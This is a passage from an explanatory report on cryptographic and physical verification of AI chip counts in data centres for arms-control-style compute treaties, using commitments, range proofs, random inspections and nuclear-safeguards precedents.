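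Neither side should choose which racks to check, because the operator would pick full ones and a hostile verifier would pick those of a government tenant. A proposal for missile silos from UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, addresses the same difficulty. A state would commit itself to a limit on deployed missiles and periodically show that certain silos were empty. Public random numbers would determine which silos it showed, and satellites would provide the images. On the campus, the operator would send the root first, and a public random number drawn afterwards would determine the racks. Satellites can't see into a data hall, so an inspector would have to go there.

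### Adding up counts that nobody has seen

Hashes cannot be added. A verifier with the hashes of seven hall counts has no way to tell whether the counts come to 100,800. For this, the operator needs another kind of commitment, which cryptographers call a Pedersen commitment:

C = g^x h^r.

Here x is the number of chips and r is a random number that the operator keeps secret. The numbers g and h are public. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number, typically hundreds of digits long.

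The random number hides the count, because for every possible x there is some r that would give the same C. The operator also cannot change the count afterwards. To open C with a different count x′, it would need a second random number r′ for which g^x h^r = g^x′ h^r′. Rearranging gives

h = g^((x − x′)/(r′ − r)),

so the operator would have worked out which power of g equals h. Nobody knows a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer when the prime is large enough. The parties must choose g and h so that neither side knows the answer from the start.

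Multiplying the commitments for the seven halls adds the exponents:

C₁ × C₂ × … × C₇ = g^(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₇) h^(r₁ + r₂ + … + r₇).

The operator declares the campus total, 100,800, and R, the sum of its seven random numbers. The verifier multiplies the seven commitments and checks that the result equals g^100,800 h^R. In the tree of accounts from the last section, this would prove that the hall accounts add up to the campus account without revealing any hall's count.

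A toy version has two halls, g = 2, h = 3 and remainders after division by 23.

| | Chips (x) | Random number (r) | Calculation | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall A | 3 | 5 | 2³ × 3⁵ = 1,944 | 12 |
| Hall B | 4 | 2 | 2⁴ × 3² = 144 | 6 |
| Total | 7 | 7 | 2⁷ × 3⁷ = 279,936 | 3 |

The verifier sees the commitments 12 and 6. It multiplies them to get 72, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23, the same as the commitment to the declared total. With numbers this small, the operator could cheat. It could find by trial and error that 2⁸ also leaves a remainder of 3, then use that to open hall A's commitment as 4 chips, with r = 9.

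The operator must use new random numbers every month. If it reused r for a hall, the verifier could divide the new commitment by the old one and get g raised to the change in the count. The verifier could then find out how many chips had arrived by trying only a few thousand values.

#### Ruling out negative chips

The counts can add up to the correct total even if one of them is negative. Suppose the operator brings 750 undeclared chips into spare space in hall 5 and commits to the true count there, 15,150. It then commits to −750 chips in the storeroom. The total remains 100,800, and inspectors who challenge hall 5 find what the record shows.

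A range proof prevents this. The operator writes the storeroom's count in binary, using eight digits for example, and commits to each digit separately. It then proves that each digit is 0 or 1 without revealing which. The verifier raises the eight commitments to the powers 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, multiplies the results and checks that the product equals the storeroom's commitment. Eight binary digits can only represent the numbers from 0 to 255, so −750 is impossible. The upper limit matters too, because an operator that had removed 750 chips from hall 3 might otherwise claim they were in the storeroom. Fourteen digits would be enough for a hall, since they can represent up to 16,383 chips.

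Perry and Zhukov propose a related method for arms control in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025). A state would commit to data about its warheads and attach short proofs that the hidden data satisfy the treaty's limits.

#### Testing each hall without seeing its count

The same arithmetic could, in principle, improve on the campus meter test in the last section. A sealed meter in each hall would commit to an estimate of the number of chips, and give the operator the estimate and the random number used in the commitment. Dividing the operator's commitment by the meter's gives a commitment to the difference between the declared count and the estimate. The operator would then have to prove that the declared count exceeds the estimate by no more than 466 chips, the strictest alarm level for a hall.

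If 750 chips were missing from hall 3 and the meter had an error of 1 per cent, the operator could not produce this proof in about 98 per cent of months. A check on the campus total would have raised an alarm in only 63 per cent of months, even under a looser rule. The verifier would learn that hall 3 had failed, but not its chip count. But the method would need a meter that neither side could tamper with, and 1 per cent is an optimistic error for a chip count based on power alone.

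### What repeated challenges reveal

The verifier cannot forget a record once it has seen it, so the exposure builds up over the years. If each round of challenges opens a fresh random share s of the racks, the average share that the verifier has seen at least once after k rounds is

1 − (1 − s)^k.

The last column below assumes that 11 racks stay empty all year and that inspectors count the chips in every rack they open.

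| Racks opened | Racks seen after one year | Racks seen after three years | Chance of finding an empty rack in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 a month | 3.4% | 10% | 32% |
| 333 once a year | 24% | 56% | 95% |
| 333 a month | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Opening four racks a month keeps almost everything sealed and works well against an operator that takes one chip from each of 750 racks, but it is weak against one that empties whole racks. The yearly check of 333 racks is much better at finding empty racks, but after three years the verifier has seen more than half the campus.

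These percentages understate the exposure if the records name tenants. In the three-tenant version of the campus, the smallest tenant has 5,800 chips, which fill about 81 racks. A verifier that opens four racks a month has a 94 per cent chance of coming across this tenant within a year. The 48 racks opened in that year, only 3.4 per cent of the total, would also let the verifier estimate the largest tenant's 80,000 chips with a standard error of about 5,900. That estimate would probably fall within the 8,000-chip margin that the p% rule is meant to protect.

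The operator can limit this by sealing each rack's record in layers, as in the North Korean scheme, and opening only the layers needed for a check.

| What the operator opens | What the inspector does | What this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Position and rack number | Confirms that the rack is there | Removal of whole racks |
| Number and model of chips | Counts the chips | Removal of chips from inside a rack |
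| Serial numbers | Reads them and tests some of the chips | Substitution |
| Tenant and network links | Compares them with contracts and cables | A forbidden tenant or a banned link |

Checking that a rack is present is quick and discloses almost nothing, but it would miss the diversion in the example, because the operator leaves the racks in place and removes the chips. Inspectors therefore have to count the chips. On this campus, counting reveals hardly anything confidential, since every rack is supposed to hold 72 chips of the same kind. Inspectors could go through 333 racks and learn only that each held the expected chips.

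Serial numbers are more sensitive, because they may show when and in which batches the operator bought its chips. The inspector could read them at the data centre, as nuclear inspectors read sensitive drawings on the state's premises, and take away only the result of the comparison. The inspector does not need the tenant's name to check whether chips have been removed or substituted.

### False records and undeclared racks

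A commitment proves that a record has not changed, but not that it was ever true. If the operator commits to 72 chips in each of the 11 racks it has emptied, every hash will match, the counts will add up to 100,800 and the range proofs will succeed. So the verifier still has to send someone to open 333 racks, as many as without cryptography. The commitment only prevents the operator from changing a rack's entry after learning the rack has been drawn.

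*The "Mailbox" Computer System for the IAEA Verification Experiment on HEU Downblending* (Aronson and Gordon, 2000) describes how the IAEA combined operator declarations with physical checks when it monitored the dilution of highly enriched uranium at Portsmouth, Ohio, in 1997 and 1998. The plant's staff entered each cylinder's number, weight and times of connection and disconnection into the mailbox, a computer inside an enclosure that the IAEA had sealed. Scales under the cylinders sent readings to a separate sealed computer every ten seconds. Two cameras watched the nine feed stations, partly to catch anyone tampering with the weights. Inspectors came at random times and compared the pipes with the drawings at five randomly selected places. To escape detection, a false entry in the mailbox would have had to agree with the scale readings and the camera footage.

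The mailbox at Portsmouth also accepted corrections. At a site with 1,400 racks, a technician will sooner or later record a repair against the wrong one. An agreement could accept any correction filed before the random draw and treat a later one as a discrepancy. It would also need to count a failure to open a record as a violation, because otherwise an operator could easily avoid an awkward challenge by claiming to have lost the random numbers needed to open it.

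Undeclared racks are a harder problem, because the operator's tree has no record of them. The North Korean scheme partly solves this by giving every point on the map a leaf. If American intelligence suspected a site, the United States would name its coordinates, and North Korea would have to prove whether it had listed the site. An unlisted site would need a special inspection, while a listed one could be inspected later. Philippe and colleagues argue that the risk of exposure gives the state a reason to list every site.

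For compute, the tree could have one leaf for every serial number a chip maker has issued. The 20.2 million leading chips in Epoch AI's count would fit in a tree of 25 levels. If an investigator found a chip in a reseller's warehouse, the verifier could submit its serial number and learn whether the state had declared it. Because each chip would have only one leaf, it would have only one declared location. This would help against what the IAEA calls "borrowing", in which one site lends material to another so that inspectors count it twice.

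The verifier still needs a suspicion before it can challenge a record. Naming a chip or a building also reveals to the other state some of what the verifier's intelligence service knows, so the verifier may hold back its best leads. Chips from an unmonitored factory would have no sealed record to challenge.

### Checking use in confidence

An operator could seal a log of computing time in the same way as a list of racks. Each day it would commit to a record of what every chip had done, and the verifier would later pick entries at random and have that work rerun. In the example of in-place diversion, the operator diverts 540,000 of the month's 72,576,000 chip-hours. If it recorded them as permitted work, rerunning about 400 randomly chosen chip-hours would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. A single rack of 72 chips could rerun that sample in under six hours.

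Rerunning the recorded work to check it would be much harder in practice. A chip in a large training run depends on results from thousands of others, so the operator would have to save what the chip received as well as what it did. Repeating the same calculation can give slightly different results, so people could dispute what counts as a match. An hour recorded as idle contains nothing to rerun. And if a forbidden customer ran an ordinary program and the operator recorded the program correctly but not the customer, the rerun would still match.

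The rerun also needs a data centre that both sides trust, so Baker and colleagues call for small "trusted clusters" that both sides can guard. These clusters would serve two of the six layers of checks in their proposal, the network taps and the sensors.

| Layer | How it would check use | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and older chips may need replacing |
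| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware near the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Trusted clusters rerun part of the declared work, and the sensors test whether the declarations account for all the computing | Someone might design code or data to fool a partial rerun |
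| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | They depend on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Interviewers look for inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence by their own means | Other states may be unable to confirm it |

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. For example, researchers still need a way to establish from the data copied by the taps that a cluster ran the declared work and nothing else.

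*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reaches a similar view from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that a treaty may have to cover secret military work. In one of its schemes, firms would install verification hardware with a single narrow purpose in their data centres, and states would build a "mutually verified data center" for computations that keep the inputs private. Both sides would have checked this centre's machines and software, so an operator could submit sensitive material for a test without handing it to the other side.

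Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. States could start using sealed records of hardware much sooner, because hash functions and additive commitments are standard tools and inspectors would mainly count chips.

Both readiness assessments date from July 2025, so they leave out anything built since. The power-monitoring method that Kimpson and colleagues tested in simulations in 2026 would belong to the sensor layer.
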